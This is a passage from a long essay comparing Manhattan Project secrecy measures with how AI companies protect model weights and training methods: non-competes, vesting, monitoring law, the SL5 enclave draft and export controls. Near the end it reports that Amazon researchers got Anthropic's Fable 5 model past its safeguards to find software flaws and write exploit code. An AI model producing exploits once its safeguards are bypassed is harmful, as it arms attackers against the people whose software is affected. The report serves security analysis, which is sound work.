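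In practice the rule was easy to evade. *Allocating Labor Supply*, a chapter in a history of the wartime agencies, notes that employers complied voluntarily and that a worker could provoke his own dismissal or ask the employment service for a certificate, which it might grant on many grounds. It concludes that the plans probably stopped few people who really wanted to change jobs. Congress never passed a national service law, so the government had no power to compel workers outside the draft to take or keep a particular job.

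The system was more useful to the project for taking workers from other firms. From October 1943 the Commission's regional directors could declare machinists and toolmakers available to the District over the protests of employers doing other urgent war work. In June 1944 the project received first priority for labour nationwide. When ordinary recruiting failed to find 2,500 electricians, the War Department arranged with their union and the industry's employers to borrow them for 90 days at a time.

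### Lomanitz and Hiskey

A draft deferment depended on the employer's support, so the Army could remove a man it distrusted by letting his deferment lapse. Rossi Lomanitz, a 21-year-old student of Oppenheimer's, worked on separating uranium isotopes at the Berkeley Radiation Laboratory. He had helped organise a union there and was a close friend of Joseph Weinberg, whom the FBI suspected of describing the work to a Communist Party organiser in a bugged conversation. Lomanitz lost his deferment in the summer of 1943. Oppenheimer protested and asked for him back once he was in the Army, but the Army sent him to the Pacific.

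According to the District's history, the draft boards always made their own decisions and the District only advised them. That may have been formally true, but a board that could not learn what a man did had little basis for keeping him at work once his employer and the Army stopped requesting it.

Clarence Hiskey, a chemist at the Chicago laboratory, was a stronger suspect. In April 1944 Army agents watched him meet Arthur Adams, a Soviet military intelligence officer. The Army called Hiskey up and posted him to Canada. While he was on the way, agents secretly searched his luggage and found seven pages of classified notes from the laboratory. When they searched it again, the notes were gone. Congressional investigators later concluded that Hiskey had also flown to Cleveland to ask another chemist, John Chapin, to take over his contacts with Adams, and that Chapin had agreed.

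The government never tried Lomanitz or Hiskey for espionage, so neither could answer the suspicion in court. Lomanitz later refused to discuss his politics with a congressional committee, and he worked for a time as a railway labourer before returning to physics. The draft ended Hiskey's access to new secrets, but it came too late to recover those he already had.

### Those who left anyway

The draft and the statements of availability did not produce a stable workforce. According to the District's figures, its Tennessee site lost an average of 17 percent of its construction workers a month in early 1944, and Hanford's rate was higher. The Tennessee Eastman Corporation, which ran one of the uranium plants, lost 6.6 percent a month in early 1945, a rate of about four-fifths of its workforce a year. That was probably no worse than normal for wartime industry, since American manufacturers overall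 lost just over 8 percent in September 1943.

At Hanford, three construction workers resigned for every one the contractor dismissed. The most common reasons for resigning were illness, moving elsewhere and working conditions. Only 2 or 3 percent of those who resigned on the two construction sites blamed wages, but pay seems to have mattered more than they admitted. When the Hanford contractor cut the working week from 58 hours to 48 in August 1943, against Groves's advice, far more electricians and steamfitters left. Groves ordered a 54-hour week in September. Turnover fell and recruitment improved because people wanted the overtime. After three months of good attendance, the contractor also paid skilled workers a bonus equal to the cost of their journey to the site, and it paid the same again after another three months.

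The project could survive this turnover because most of the people leaving knew very little. The Army used its stronger controls on the few thousand who knew more, though it sometimes let even one of them leave.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had come to Los Alamos with the British team, so the Army could hardly draft him. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had given up its bomb project and asked to return to Britain. By his 1985 account, security officers produced a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland and hand over the secrets. He showed that the central charges were false, and James Chadwick, who led the British team, arranged for him to leave. Rotblat agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was going and to say instead that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. A box of his research notes and letters vanished on the train to New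 York, and he sailed on Christmas Eve. The authorities thus let a physicist they had suspected of spying go home with his knowledge of the project.

### Non-competes

The United States has not drafted anyone since 1973. A company's closest equivalent to a statement of availability is a non-compete agreement, in which an employee promises not to work for a rival for some time after leaving. California has refused to enforce these agreements since 1872, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. In 2008 the state's Supreme Court refused to make an exception for limited ones. Since January 2024 the ban has applied regardless of where the employee signed the agreement, and workers can sue an employer that tries to enforce one.

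In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission adopted a rule that would have banned nearly all non-competes nationwide. A federal judge in Texas struck it down that August, before it took effect, and the Commission dropped its appeal in September 2025. State law therefore still governs non-competes, and courts in New York and many other states enforce those they consider reasonable.

An AI laboratory in San Francisco can copy the internal barriers of quantitative trading firms but can't make departing staff stay out of the industry for a year. This weakens Aschenbrenner's argument that AI companies could keep secrets as well as those firms do. Many of the firms are in New York, Chicago or London, and they often pay departing staff to stay out of the industry for a year or more. By the time a trader joins a rival, much of what the trader knows is out of date.

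AI companies also cannot agree not to recruit one another's staff, as employers did under the Manpower Commission's plans. Apple, Google, Intel and three other firms made such agreements in the 2000s. The Justice Department forced them to stop in 2010 because the agreements broke competition law, and four of the companies later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit by their workers.

Google DeepMind has more power to restrict departing staff because many of its employees are in London. English courts enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate interest, such as confidential information, and goes no further than necessary. *Business Insider* reported in April 2025 that DeepMind imposed six-month non-competes on some staff in Britain, and year-long ones on some senior researchers, while continuing to pay them. Employers can also keep people away from work during a long notice period,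 a practice called garden leave. DeepMind said it used such terms selectively and that they were in line with the market.

A year away sets a researcher back badly in a field that changes this fast. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote in 2025 that DeepMind staff were contacting him in despair about how to escape their non-competes, and he urged people not to sign them. The British government published options for restricting the clauses that November, including a ban. A DeepMind researcher who moved to California could argue that the state's 2024 law voids the agreement, though an English court might disagree.

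### Pay and unvested shares

American AI companies mostly use vesting shares, rather than legal restraints, to keep employees. Employees gain ownership of the shares in instalments, traditionally over four years with nothing in the first year, and anyone who leaves early gives up the rest. This works like Hanford's travel bonus on a much larger scale. *The Wall Street Journal* calculated that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025.

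A rival can remove the financial penalty for leaving by paying recruits for the shares they would lose. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, replied that only a few senior people had received offers on that scale. Press reports that summer put one package, for the 24-year-old researcher Matt Deitke, at about $250 million over four years. When several OpenAI researchers left for Meta, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something" and promised to review their pay.

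Competition has also weakened vesting. Reuters reported in May 2025 that OpenAI had offered $2 million bonuses and at least $20 million in extra shares to senior researchers who were thinking of leaving, some of whom had to stay only a year to collect the bonus. Google DeepMind shortened the vesting period on some awards from four years to three. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had dropped the six-month wait before new employees' first shares vested, which made it easier to recruit people but also easier for them to leave.

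Whole teams move too. In July 2025 Google paid about $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, a maker of AI coding tools, and hired its chief executive and some of its researchers. In January 2026, less than a year after the start-up Thinking Machines Lab launched publicly, two of its co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI with a colleague. By February half of the 12 founders of Elon Musk's xAI had left.

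Even so, AI companies lose people far more slowly than the wartime plants did. SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks careers, estimated in 2025 that Anthropic still employed 80 percent of the people it had hired at least two years earlier, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind and 67 percent at OpenAI. But the people who left Tennessee Eastman were mostly operators with little to reveal, while a researcher who leaves OpenAI may understand its best training method and is most valuable to its competitors. SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way.

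A company could afford to pay its most important people much more to stay. If 30 people know the details of a breakthrough, an extra $20 million each would cost $600 million, a small part of what a leading company spends on computing. That might keep people who are comparing job offers, but it won't keep someone who wants to start a company, as the group that left OpenAI to found Anthropic did, or someone who objects to the work, as Joseph Rotblat did when he left the Manhattan Project.

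### What xAI could sue for

When an employee leaves, the company can sue over stolen secrets but not over the departure. xAI has sued both a former engineer, Xuechen Li, and OpenAI, where he had accepted a job. Its August 2025 suit against Li alleged that he had copied confidential files about its Grok chatbot to a personal device around the time he sold about $7 million of xAI shares. The court temporarily barred him from working on generative AI for a competitor. Federal trade-secret law forbids judges to stop someone from taking a job merely because of what that person knows, but it allows them to impose conditions when there is evidence of a threatened theft. The alleged copying gave xAI such evidence.

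In September xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching staff and encouraging them to bring secrets with them. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case on 24 February 2026. She wrote that xAI had pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, only to "eight former xAI employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed* adds that xAI had not alleged that any of them used stolen secrets at OpenAI.

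Lin let xAI amend its complaint, and the new version centred on Li. On 15 June she dismissed that version with prejudice, so xAI can't file the case again. She found that xAI had still not adequately alleged that OpenAI induced Li to take anything, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reported. She was judging only xAI's allegations, before either side had to produce evidence, and her ruling did not decide xAI's separate suit against Li.

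For other companies, the most important part of the June ruling concerns job interviews and first days at work. Lin held that asking a new hire about past work doesn't amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Sarah Tishler, a litigator at the law firm Beck Reed Riden, told *Ars Technica* that xAI had to show that OpenAI received and used its secrets, and that suspicious timing, aggressive recruiting and even downloaded files were not enough on their own.

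A company that suspects a departing employee of taking model weights can look for records of the copying, since the files run to terabytes, but taking knowledge of a training method may leave no trace. A researcher who remembers that one approach failed at great expense can steer a new team away from it, and the old employer would struggle to prove that this happened or that the advice came from its secrets. The rival can also use the knowledge immediately because it already has the chips and engineers, whereas the Soviet Union first had to build its plants.

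A Californian company's best remaining protection is to delay researchers' departures, because many training methods lose their value as rivals discover them. It could offer departing researchers six months' full pay to stay on its staff without access to new work. But they could refuse, and a rival that wanted their knowledge while it was still current would have good reason to outbid the offer.

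## Isolated sites and watched communications

The Army could discourage scientists from leaving the bomb project, but it also worried about whom they met on their days off. At Los Alamos, it housed them on a guarded mesa, read their letters and limited their trips. AI researchers work in city offices and go home at night, and the law gives their employers little control over what they do there. But AI companies already keep their model weights in guarded data centres, and security engineers have proposed isolating those buildings more completely than the Army isolated Los Alamos.

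### Three sites

The Second War Powers Act of 1942 let the Army occupy land as soon as it filed a condemnation case, and settle the price later. In Tennessee it took nearly 60,000 acres, and some families had only weeks to leave. Smith, the historian of the site's Y-12 uranium plant, writes that officials told the state's governor about the project only in July 1943. At Hanford the Army cleared two farming towns, and about 1,500 people lost their homes. Groves wanted that site to be remote partly because a reactor accident might have killed people nearby. At Los Alamos the Forest Service already owned most of the mesa, so the Army only had to buy out a boys' boarding school and some homesteaders. A company that wants a remote site has to find willing sellers, and often has to explain its plans at a public planning meeting.

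Los Alamos had the tightest perimeter. According to the Department of Energy, a woven-wire fence nine and a half feet high enclosed the laboratory buildings. It was topped with barbed wire and had alarms and 159 floodlights. A second fence enclosed the town, and military police guarded its two gates. Badge colours showed which areas a person could enter, and visitors to the outlying test sites had to be on a list. The National Park Service notes that even children wore badges. Driving licences and birth certificates gave the address as a post office box in Santa Fe, usually Box 1663. New arrivals reported to an unmarked office in Santa Fe, which the mathematician Nicholas Metropolis found only by working out which door had no number.

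Oak Ridge, the town the Army built on the Tennessee site, had about 75,000 residents by 1945, and many other workers commuted. The Army put barriers at crucial points along its boundary. At Hanford, the operating staff lived in Richland, some 30 miles from the reactors, which would have looked to a casual visitor like any other wartime boomtown (the Department of Energy compares the three towns). The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014) describes tall barbed-wire fences around every site, but Richland had nothing like the fence at Los Alamos.

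The isolation of Los Alamos also had gaps. Residents dealt regularly with people from the nearby San Ildefonso Pueblo, some of whom came up the hill to work. The physicist Richard Feynman liked to tell how he found a hole that workmen had cut in the fence. By his account, he went out through the gate and in through the hole several times, until the guard noticed that he kept leaving without coming back.

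### Opened mail and monitored calls

From December 1943, censors at Los Alamos read all incoming and outgoing private mail, reviewed telegrams and listened to some long-distance calls. Groves later claimed that the scientists had asked for the censorship, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *Mail Censorship … A (Mostly) Serious Business In Los Alamos*. But Feynman said the authorities asked the staff to volunteer because they could not legally open the mail of people inside the United States. Residents left their outgoing letters unsealed, and the censor read and sealed them.

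If Feynman was right, the mail censorship rested on consent, at least for civilians, much as a company's monitoring does. But refusing would have been awkward for someone who lived behind the fence and whose draft deferment depended on the laboratory. Soldiers had no choice. People who wrote to Los Alamos had not consented, and Jean Wilson, a resident, recalled that they were not supposed to know that anyone read their letters, though Paul Numerof, a young soldier there, remembered that every letter he received carried a printed notice that a censor had opened it.

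The censors removed names, locations and any mention of the work, under rules that Groves and Oppenheimer had agreed on. They also questioned Feynman about the coded puzzles he sent his wife, who was in a sanatorium in Albuquerque, and asked him to stop.

The Nuclear Museum notes that records of censorship at Oak Ridge and Hanford are thinner, but intelligence staff at Hanford also opened mail and listened to long-distance calls. At Oak Ridge, security officers recruited residents to report on their colleagues by mail, addressing the reports to a fictitious Knoxville firm, the Acme Credit Corporation. One Hanford worker was gone the day after showing friends in the mess hall a sliver of reactor graphite.

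These methods were also easy to abuse. In an interview published by Voices of the Manhattan Project, a former Hanford agent recalled that when colleagues did not invite him to a party, he hid microphones in the house where they held it and learned that they hated the intelligence officers.

Staff at Los Alamos had to register their travel plans and report chance meetings with outside friends in detail. At first they could leave the immediate area only in emergencies. The Army relaxed this rule in autumn 1944, though by the Department of Energy's account Santa Fe and Albuquerque remained off limits. The ban can't have been strictly enforced, since Feynman regularly visited his wife in Albuquerque. The Army also posted security men throughout the nearby towns.

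### How the secrets left

On 2 June 1945 Fuchs drove to Santa Fe and described the plutonium bomb to Harry Gold, a Philadelphia chemist who carried papers for Soviet intelligence. The next morning Gold went to the Albuquerque apartment where David Greenglass spent weekends with his wife, and paid him $500 for sketches and notes. That summer another courier, Lona Cohen, travelled to Albuquerque to collect papers from Theodore Hall. The Army had men in both towns, but they stopped none of these exchanges.

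The spies also used the leave that the Army gave them to meet their contacts, so couriers did not have to enter the site. Hall first approached the Soviets in New York while on leave in October 1944. Greenglass handed over drawings there in January 1945, and the following month Fuchs met Gold at the Massachusetts home of Fuchs's sister.

The fence was meant to keep strangers away from papers and equipment, and it seems to have worked, although investigators found no Axis agents trying to get in. It was also meant to make unusual contacts easier to notice, since people who rarely left the site or met outsiders would stand out when they did. This largely failed, because once hundreds of people were making weekend trips, a physicist meeting a stranger on a street in Santa Fe did not look unusual.

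Security officers did much better in Berkeley and Chicago, where the laboratories stood in ordinary cities. They caught suspects because they were already watching Communist Party organisers and Soviet officials and could see who visited them. They had no such lead to Gold. The Berkeley suspects were also less careful, which weakens the comparison a little, but it suggests that knowing which outsiders to watch mattered more than isolating the staff.

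Isolation did not protect a site from a spy the Army had posted there. George Koval, one of the spies Smith lists at Oak Ridge, was a trained Soviet military intelligence officer whom the US Army drafted and assigned to the Special Engineer Detachment. His job monitoring radiation took him into many buildings. He left the country in 1948, before American investigators had identified him.

### What an employer can watch

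An AI company can see far more of its employees' work than the Army could. Its systems can record every file a researcher opens, every message sent on the office network and every attempt to copy data. But the company sees almost nothing of what its researchers do outside work. They have friends, partners and former colleagues at rival companies, and nobody would think it odd for them to have dinner together.

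The federal Wiretap Act, which prosecutors used against the OpenAI engineer over the hidden recorder, also applies to his employer. It forbids intercepting calls, conversations or electronic messages without permission, but one party's consent is usually enough. Employers get that consent by having staff sign a monitoring policy. A related statute on stored messages exempts whoever provides the service, so a company can generally read email on its own servers, but it can't use a saved password to open an employee's private email account.

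California is stricter about conversations, requiring everyone in a confidential call or meeting to consent to being recorded. An employee who has signed a monitoring policy can't consent for a friend on the other end of the line, so the company has to announce that it is recording. Secretly monitoring outsiders, as Los Alamos did, would be a crime there, and people recorded illegally can sue for $5,000 per violation.

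An employer can monitor company equipment that an employee takes home. In 2002 a California appeals court ruled on the case of an insurance executive who had signed a policy allowing his employer to monitor the computer it gave him for home use. The court held that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the computer's contents. An AI company could therefore inspect a work laptop at a researcher's home if the researcher had clear notice, but it could not turn on the microphone to listen to family conversations.

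Personal devices have much more protection. California bars employers from asking for the passwords to workers' private accounts, including email, text messages and social media. However, an employer investigating misconduct can ask for relevant material from those accounts. Employers can also require staff to install security software on a phone before using it for work email, and can ban phones from certain rooms. State law prohibits attaching a tracking device to an employee's own car without the owner's consent. A company may hire a licensed investigator to follow someone in public, though staff who found out would probably look for other jobs.

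Since 2023 California's privacy law has also required large employers to tell staff what personal information they collect about them and why, and to let them see it on request. Federal labour law forbids employers from spying on union organising. An investigation like the one into Lomanitz and his union at Berkeley would be legally risky for a private employer, even if it began with a real suspicion of espionage.

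### Networks instead of fences

Because a company can't isolate its people, engineers have concentrated on isolating the machines. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) argues that the data centres that train frontier models are a distinct kind of target because so much value sits in one place. Most already have fences, guards and locked cages, although a cloud provider often owns the building. They also have fast connections to the outside world, which a thief who controls one of the machines can use from another continent.

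The most detailed plan for cutting those connections is the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from March 2026. The task force behind it includes security staff from AI companies, chip suppliers and data centre operators, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The standard is meant to let a company reach RAND's top security level by 2028 or 2029, and put the protections into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specially designed chips.

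Under the draft, all work on the most sensitive models would take place on a network with no internet connection. The weights would be kept in "weight enclaves" within that network, each confined to a single building. Only tested and cryptographically signed software could run in an enclave, and researchers could not write or try out code there. They would send requests from the wider network and get back results.

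Every result has to leave the enclave through a device that physically limits how fast data can pass. Because the weights are so large, this makes them slow to copy. The draft leaves each company to set its own limit, but suppose it is one megabit per second and the model takes up one terabyte. The link could then carry about 30,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, enough to return answers to several hundred researchers at once. Copying the weights would take about three months, even if a thief had the whole link and nobody noticed. Copying a less precise version, with the numbers rounded off, might take half that time.

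The limit works only if useful output is much smaller than the model, as the draft acknowledges. A public chatbot that sends its customers ten million tokens a second transmits a terabyte of text in about seven hours. A thief who hid a terabyte of stolen weights in one hundredth of that traffic would have them all in a month. The draft avoids this problem by keeping public services off the network. It is meant for a company close to automating AI research, whose strongest models might earn more by doing research inside the company than by answering customers. A company that depends on sales would have to put a copy of its best model somewhere less safe.

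The draft would also make training harder. Enclaves in different buildings could not be networked together, so anything too large for the data limit would have to be moved between them on encrypted drives. Companies that spread one training run over several data centres might have to stop or find a new method. The draft lists this as an open question, because even two encryption devices from different manufacturers might not protect a long-distance link from a leading intelligence agency.

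An isolated network still needs secure rooms. People would use this network in a "red zone" built to rules adapted from those for American intelligence facilities. The walls, floor and ceiling would block sound and radio signals, and interlocking doors would admit one person at a time. The room would have no wireless devices, cameras or microphones, and no windows unless fire regulations required them. A government official approves each intelligence facility, but the company's own security chief would approve these sites. Offices in San Francisco could join the network if they met the same standard, so employees would not have to move to New Mexico.

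Nevo told AI Frontiers that SL5 would not require a whole company to work in such rooms, because its rules would apply only to small groups handling the most sensitive parts. The draft is more demanding, since it also puts ordinary research on the isolated network and lets only people with its highest internal clearance enter a red zone without an escort. Either most researchers would need the vetting meant for the few custodians of the weights, or the custodians would spend much of their time escorting researchers.

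### What companies had by 2026

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun limiting the flow of data out of the systems that hold its model weights, and that access to the weights needed approval from two people. It called the data limits preliminary. In February 2026 it released Claude Opus 4.6 under the same protections, without claiming that they would stop a government that recruited Anthropic's staff or targeted the company with its best hackers. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI kept some sensitive technology on computers with no network connection, required fingerprints at certain doors and blocked unapproved internet connections.

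None of these measures amounts to SL5. Anthropic's are known from its own account and OpenAI's from a newspaper report. Neither source gives the figure that would matter most, how long it would take to copy the weights out at the permitted rate. Security leaders at both companies contributed to the SL5 draft, which notes that contributors do not necessarily endorse it.

### Why ideas are harder to isolate

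For weights that a company uses only internally, a well-built enclave could replace most of what the fence at Los Alamos did. It might do better, because a limit on data works even if no one has spotted the thief. But people still have to run the enclave. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, took files from classified networks that had no internet connection. Anne Neuberger, who later became the agency's chief risk officer, told AI Frontiers that the agency then began requiring two authorised people to approve sensitive actions. The draft has the same rule for handling weights, so a spy would have to recruit or deceive a second employee.

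The data limit does not protect a method. At one megabit per second, a 2,000-word description of a new training technique could be sent out in about a tenth of a second. Lowering the limit a thousandfold would delay the thief by less than two minutes and make the model almost unusable for the staff. A researcher who understands the technique could also pass it on without using the network.

RAND's report on algorithmic insights describes completely isolating these insights as extremely difficult and perhaps infeasible. Its fourth security level calls for soundproofed rooms and permits remote work only from approved fixed locations. The fifth adds a ban on remote work, restrictions on travel and, potentially, on-site living quarters, which is close to life at Los Alamos. The security specialists RAND consulted disagreed about whether such measures were worthwhile. Those from traditional cybersecurity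 tended to doubt the need for the most elaborate physical protection, while those from the intelligence agencies mostly thought it essential against a state.

A company could build living quarters for its staff, but it could not stop them from going to town or read the letters their friends sent them. The Army could do both at Los Alamos, yet Klaus Fuchs still gave the bomb design to Harry Gold, a Soviet courier. RAND's experts agreed more readily on dividing up knowledge, which doesn't require a closed site, than on isolating the people who have it.

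## Vetting staff and employing foreign nationals

Many of the scientists at Los Alamos were foreigners or recent immigrants, some from countries at war with the United States. The Army could take that risk partly because the government could investigate them, restrict their travel and, if necessary, detain them. AI companies also depend on researchers from abroad, but they have weaker ways of checking them and no power to restrain them. In June 2026, the government barred Anthropic for two weeks from letting its foreign staff use its newest models without a licence.

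### Refugees and a British mission

Refugees helped start the American bomb project. Leo Szilard and Eugene Wigner, both Hungarian-born, prompted the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein warned Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. Enrico Fermi, who left Italy in 1938 because its new racial laws threatened his Jewish wife, led the team in Chicago that started the first reactor. Hans Bethe, who ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos, had lost his university post in Germany under the Nazis.

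In August 1940, Army intelligence called Fermi a Fascist and Szilard pro-German, and recommended against employing either on secret work, although Szilard had spent much of the previous eighteen months trying to keep fission results from German physicists. The project employed both men anyway. Under a law of June 1940, foreigners who worked for contractors could see secret plans only if the head of the government department concerned agreed in writing, so the department head could make an exception for someone the project needed.

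Excluding foreigners sometimes had odd results. Bethe recalled that the Army classified his theory of how shells penetrate armour, and that he then couldn't read it because he was not yet a citizen. Britain kept Otto Frisch, an Austrian refugee, out of its secret radar research, which left him free to think about uranium. In March 1940 he and the German-born Rudolf Peierls worked out that a bomb might need only a small amount of uranium-235. The committee that examined their idea initially excluded them from its meetings.

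After Britain and the United States agreed in August 1943 to work together on the bomb, about two dozen scientists from the British side went to Los Alamos. Frisch quickly became a British citizen so that he could go. Joseph Rotblat wouldn't give up his Polish citizenship, and James Chadwick, who led the mission, persuaded Groves to accept him without British citizenship. Groves relied on the British government to vouch for the mission's members, including Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who was already passing secrets to the Soviet Union.

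### What the government could do to an enemy alien

Fermi became an enemy alien in December 1941, when the United States went to war with Italy. The Alien Enemies Act of 1798 allows the president in wartime to restrict or detain citizens of a hostile country without trial. Under the rules that followed, enemy aliens had to register, hand over cameras and short-wave radios, and ask a US attorney for permission to travel. Fermi needed this permission for his trips between New York and Chicago while the work was moving there. The government lifted the restrictions on Italians on 12 October 1942, seven weeks before he started the reactor. The Army later gave him a bodyguard and a false name, Henry Farmer, and he became a citizen in July 1944.

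Groves wanted to use the power of detention against Szilard, whose attacks on compartmentalisation annoyed him. In October 1942 he drafted a letter for Stimson, the Secretary of War, to send to the Attorney General. It described Szilard as an enemy alien and asked the government to intern him for the rest of the war. Stimson refused to sign. Arthur Compton, Szilard's superior in Chicago, had also resisted removing him from the laboratory.

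Groves had no evidence that Szilard was disloyal but wanted to be rid of a critic. The case is a good reason not to let the head of a secret project have the final say over detention. Szilard stayed in Chicago and became a citizen in March 1943, though the Army still had him followed. An agent who trailed him in Washington that June reported that he liked delicatessens, was absent-minded, and sometimes went out without his coat.

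Most people on the project, foreign or American, faced only an ordinary investigation. The Army sent their fingerprints to the FBI, and agents questioned the former employers and neighbours of people who would see important secrets. That method worked poorly for refugees, whose old neighbours and police records were in enemy territory. The government's best safeguard with them was to keep watching them after they were hired.

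### Counting foreign researchers

AI companies publish no breakdown of their staff by nationality, and the available estimates measure different things. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), CSET determined that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. That definition includes many American citizens, both naturalized immigrants and people born in the United States who earned degrees abroad.

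*The New York Times* reported in March 2024 that 38 percent of top AI researchers working in the United States came from China and 37 percent were American. The figures came from the Global AI Talent Tracker by MacroPolo, a research group that studied China's economy, which judged researchers' origins by the country where they took their first degree. Just Security describes the 38 percent more broadly, as the share of researchers at leading AI conferences who took their first degree in China, and gives the main conference as NeurIPS 2024. That year must be wrong, because the conference took place nine months after the *Times* report. The papers probably came from the 2022 conference.

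*Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus 2025) cites estimates that about 72 percent of elite AI researchers earned their first degree outside the United States. This is close to CSET's figure, but neither figure measures current citizenship.

*Under the Radar* (2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, gives a higher estimate for the companies themselves. It says that over half of the researchers at top AI companies are foreign nationals, and that "perhaps as much as 50%" of all their researchers are unvetted Chinese nationals. It attributes the first figure to the institute's own research but gives no method for either. The two are hard to reconcile unless the first is well above half, because otherwise the companies would employ almost no researchers from India, Canada or Britain. The second figure is also higher than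 MacroPolo's 38 percent, which includes people who have since become Americans. The companies may differ from the field as a whole, but 50 percent looks too high.

The institute's word "unvetted" is also doubtful, since companies don't publish what checks they run. Still, a large share of researchers are foreign nationals by every estimate, and a company that lost them would struggle to replace them.

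### What an employer can find out

A government vetting someone can search its own intelligence files, ask friendly governments for theirs and send investigators to interview people. A company has to rely on public records, references and what the applicant tells it. It can't ask the FBI whether an applicant has been meeting a foreign intelligence officer. If the applicant grew up abroad, the company may struggle to confirm even ordinary facts, as the Army did with refugees.

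Discrimination law limits how a company can use what it knows about a person's nationality. Immigration law protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents from discrimination by citizenship status, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. Civil rights law forbids discrimination by national origin, including against people on temporary visas. A company that decided on its own to keep Chinese-born engineers away from its model weights would probably break the law, though it could lawfully obey a government order that restricted people by citizenship.

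Employers often make mistakes about hiring foreign nationals when export controls are involved. Mays, Berk and Whitten, lawyers at Sheppard Mullin, advise them not to say in job advertisements that export rules require citizenship, and to check the citizenship or immigration status only of people whose jobs involve controlled technology. If a new employee needs a licence, the Justice Department expects the employer, when practical, to keep that person away from the technology for a reasonable time while the licence is pending. In 2023 the department sued SpaceX for allegedly refusing to hire refugees and people granted asylum, after the company had said that export rules allowed it to hire only citizens and permanent residents. The department dropped the case in 2025.

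California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer pays another firm to report on someone's character or way of life. The employer must explain the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, get the person's written permission and offer a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, a non-profit that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because an applicant should not see a counterintelligence assessment. Just Security suggests that Congress could override the disclosure rules for a few sensitive AI jobs.

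Lyons's objection is strongest for routine vetting. The Act drops the notice requirement when an employer already suspects someone of misconduct, and a company that investigates with its own staff avoids most of the Act, although it must generally share any public records it finds. Large AI companies therefore have a good reason to employ their own investigators, but small companies can less easily afford them.

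Intelligence agencies also use lie detectors, which measure physical reactions such as pulse and sweating while a person answers questions. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or even suggesting a test. The Act exempts government employers, and federal agencies can test the staff of some contractors who do intelligence or nuclear weapons work. Security firms that guard certain sensitive sites and companies that make or distribute controlled drugs can test some applicants.

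Any private employer can ask an employee to take a polygraph test during an investigation into a specific loss, including one from industrial espionage, if the employee had access to what is missing and the employer gives its reasons for suspicion in writing. It can't dismiss the employee for refusing or failing the test without other evidence. California law also forbids private employers from requiring the test. OpenAI could therefore have asked an engineer it reasonably suspected of planting the recorder to take a test, but it couldn't have tested everyone who used the conference room.

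Companies may not lose much by lacking the power to polygraph their staff. In 2003 the National Research Council reviewed the evidence and found polygraphs too inaccurate for general employee screening. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while he was selling secrets to Moscow.

### When a conversation counts as an export

Export law, unlike employment law, makes nationality central. The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces, require a licence to send certain goods and technologies to certain countries. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the regulations treat it as an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Lawyers call this a deemed export. For example, showing a controlled design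 to an Indian engineer in California counts as an export to India.

Under the rule, a foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee, so it covers an engineer on a work visa but not one with a green card. It wouldn't have applied to Linwei Ding, the Google engineer convicted of stealing trade secrets, or to Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer charged over the recorder at OpenAI, because both were permanent residents.

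Wilful violations of export law carry up to 20 years in prison, more than the maximum for stealing a trade secret on behalf of a foreign government. That would be a strong deterrent if the controls covered AI companies' main secrets, but they mostly don't. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled the weights of the most capable models. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

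The deemed-export rule can apply to an AI company that stores no controlled documents. A Just Security article argues that some of a model's answers may count as controlled technology. An employee on a work visa who tests whether an unreleased model can help design a weapon might receive controlled information if the test succeeds. In most industries a company can list its controlled files in advance, but an AI company may not know what its model can produce until someone tests it.

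### The letters of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Their report reached the government, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

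At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter requires one company to get a licence for a named item, without a published rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce had often sent these letters to companies selling chips or chipmaking equipment to China, but usually about particular buyers. This one required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could have either model. That included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

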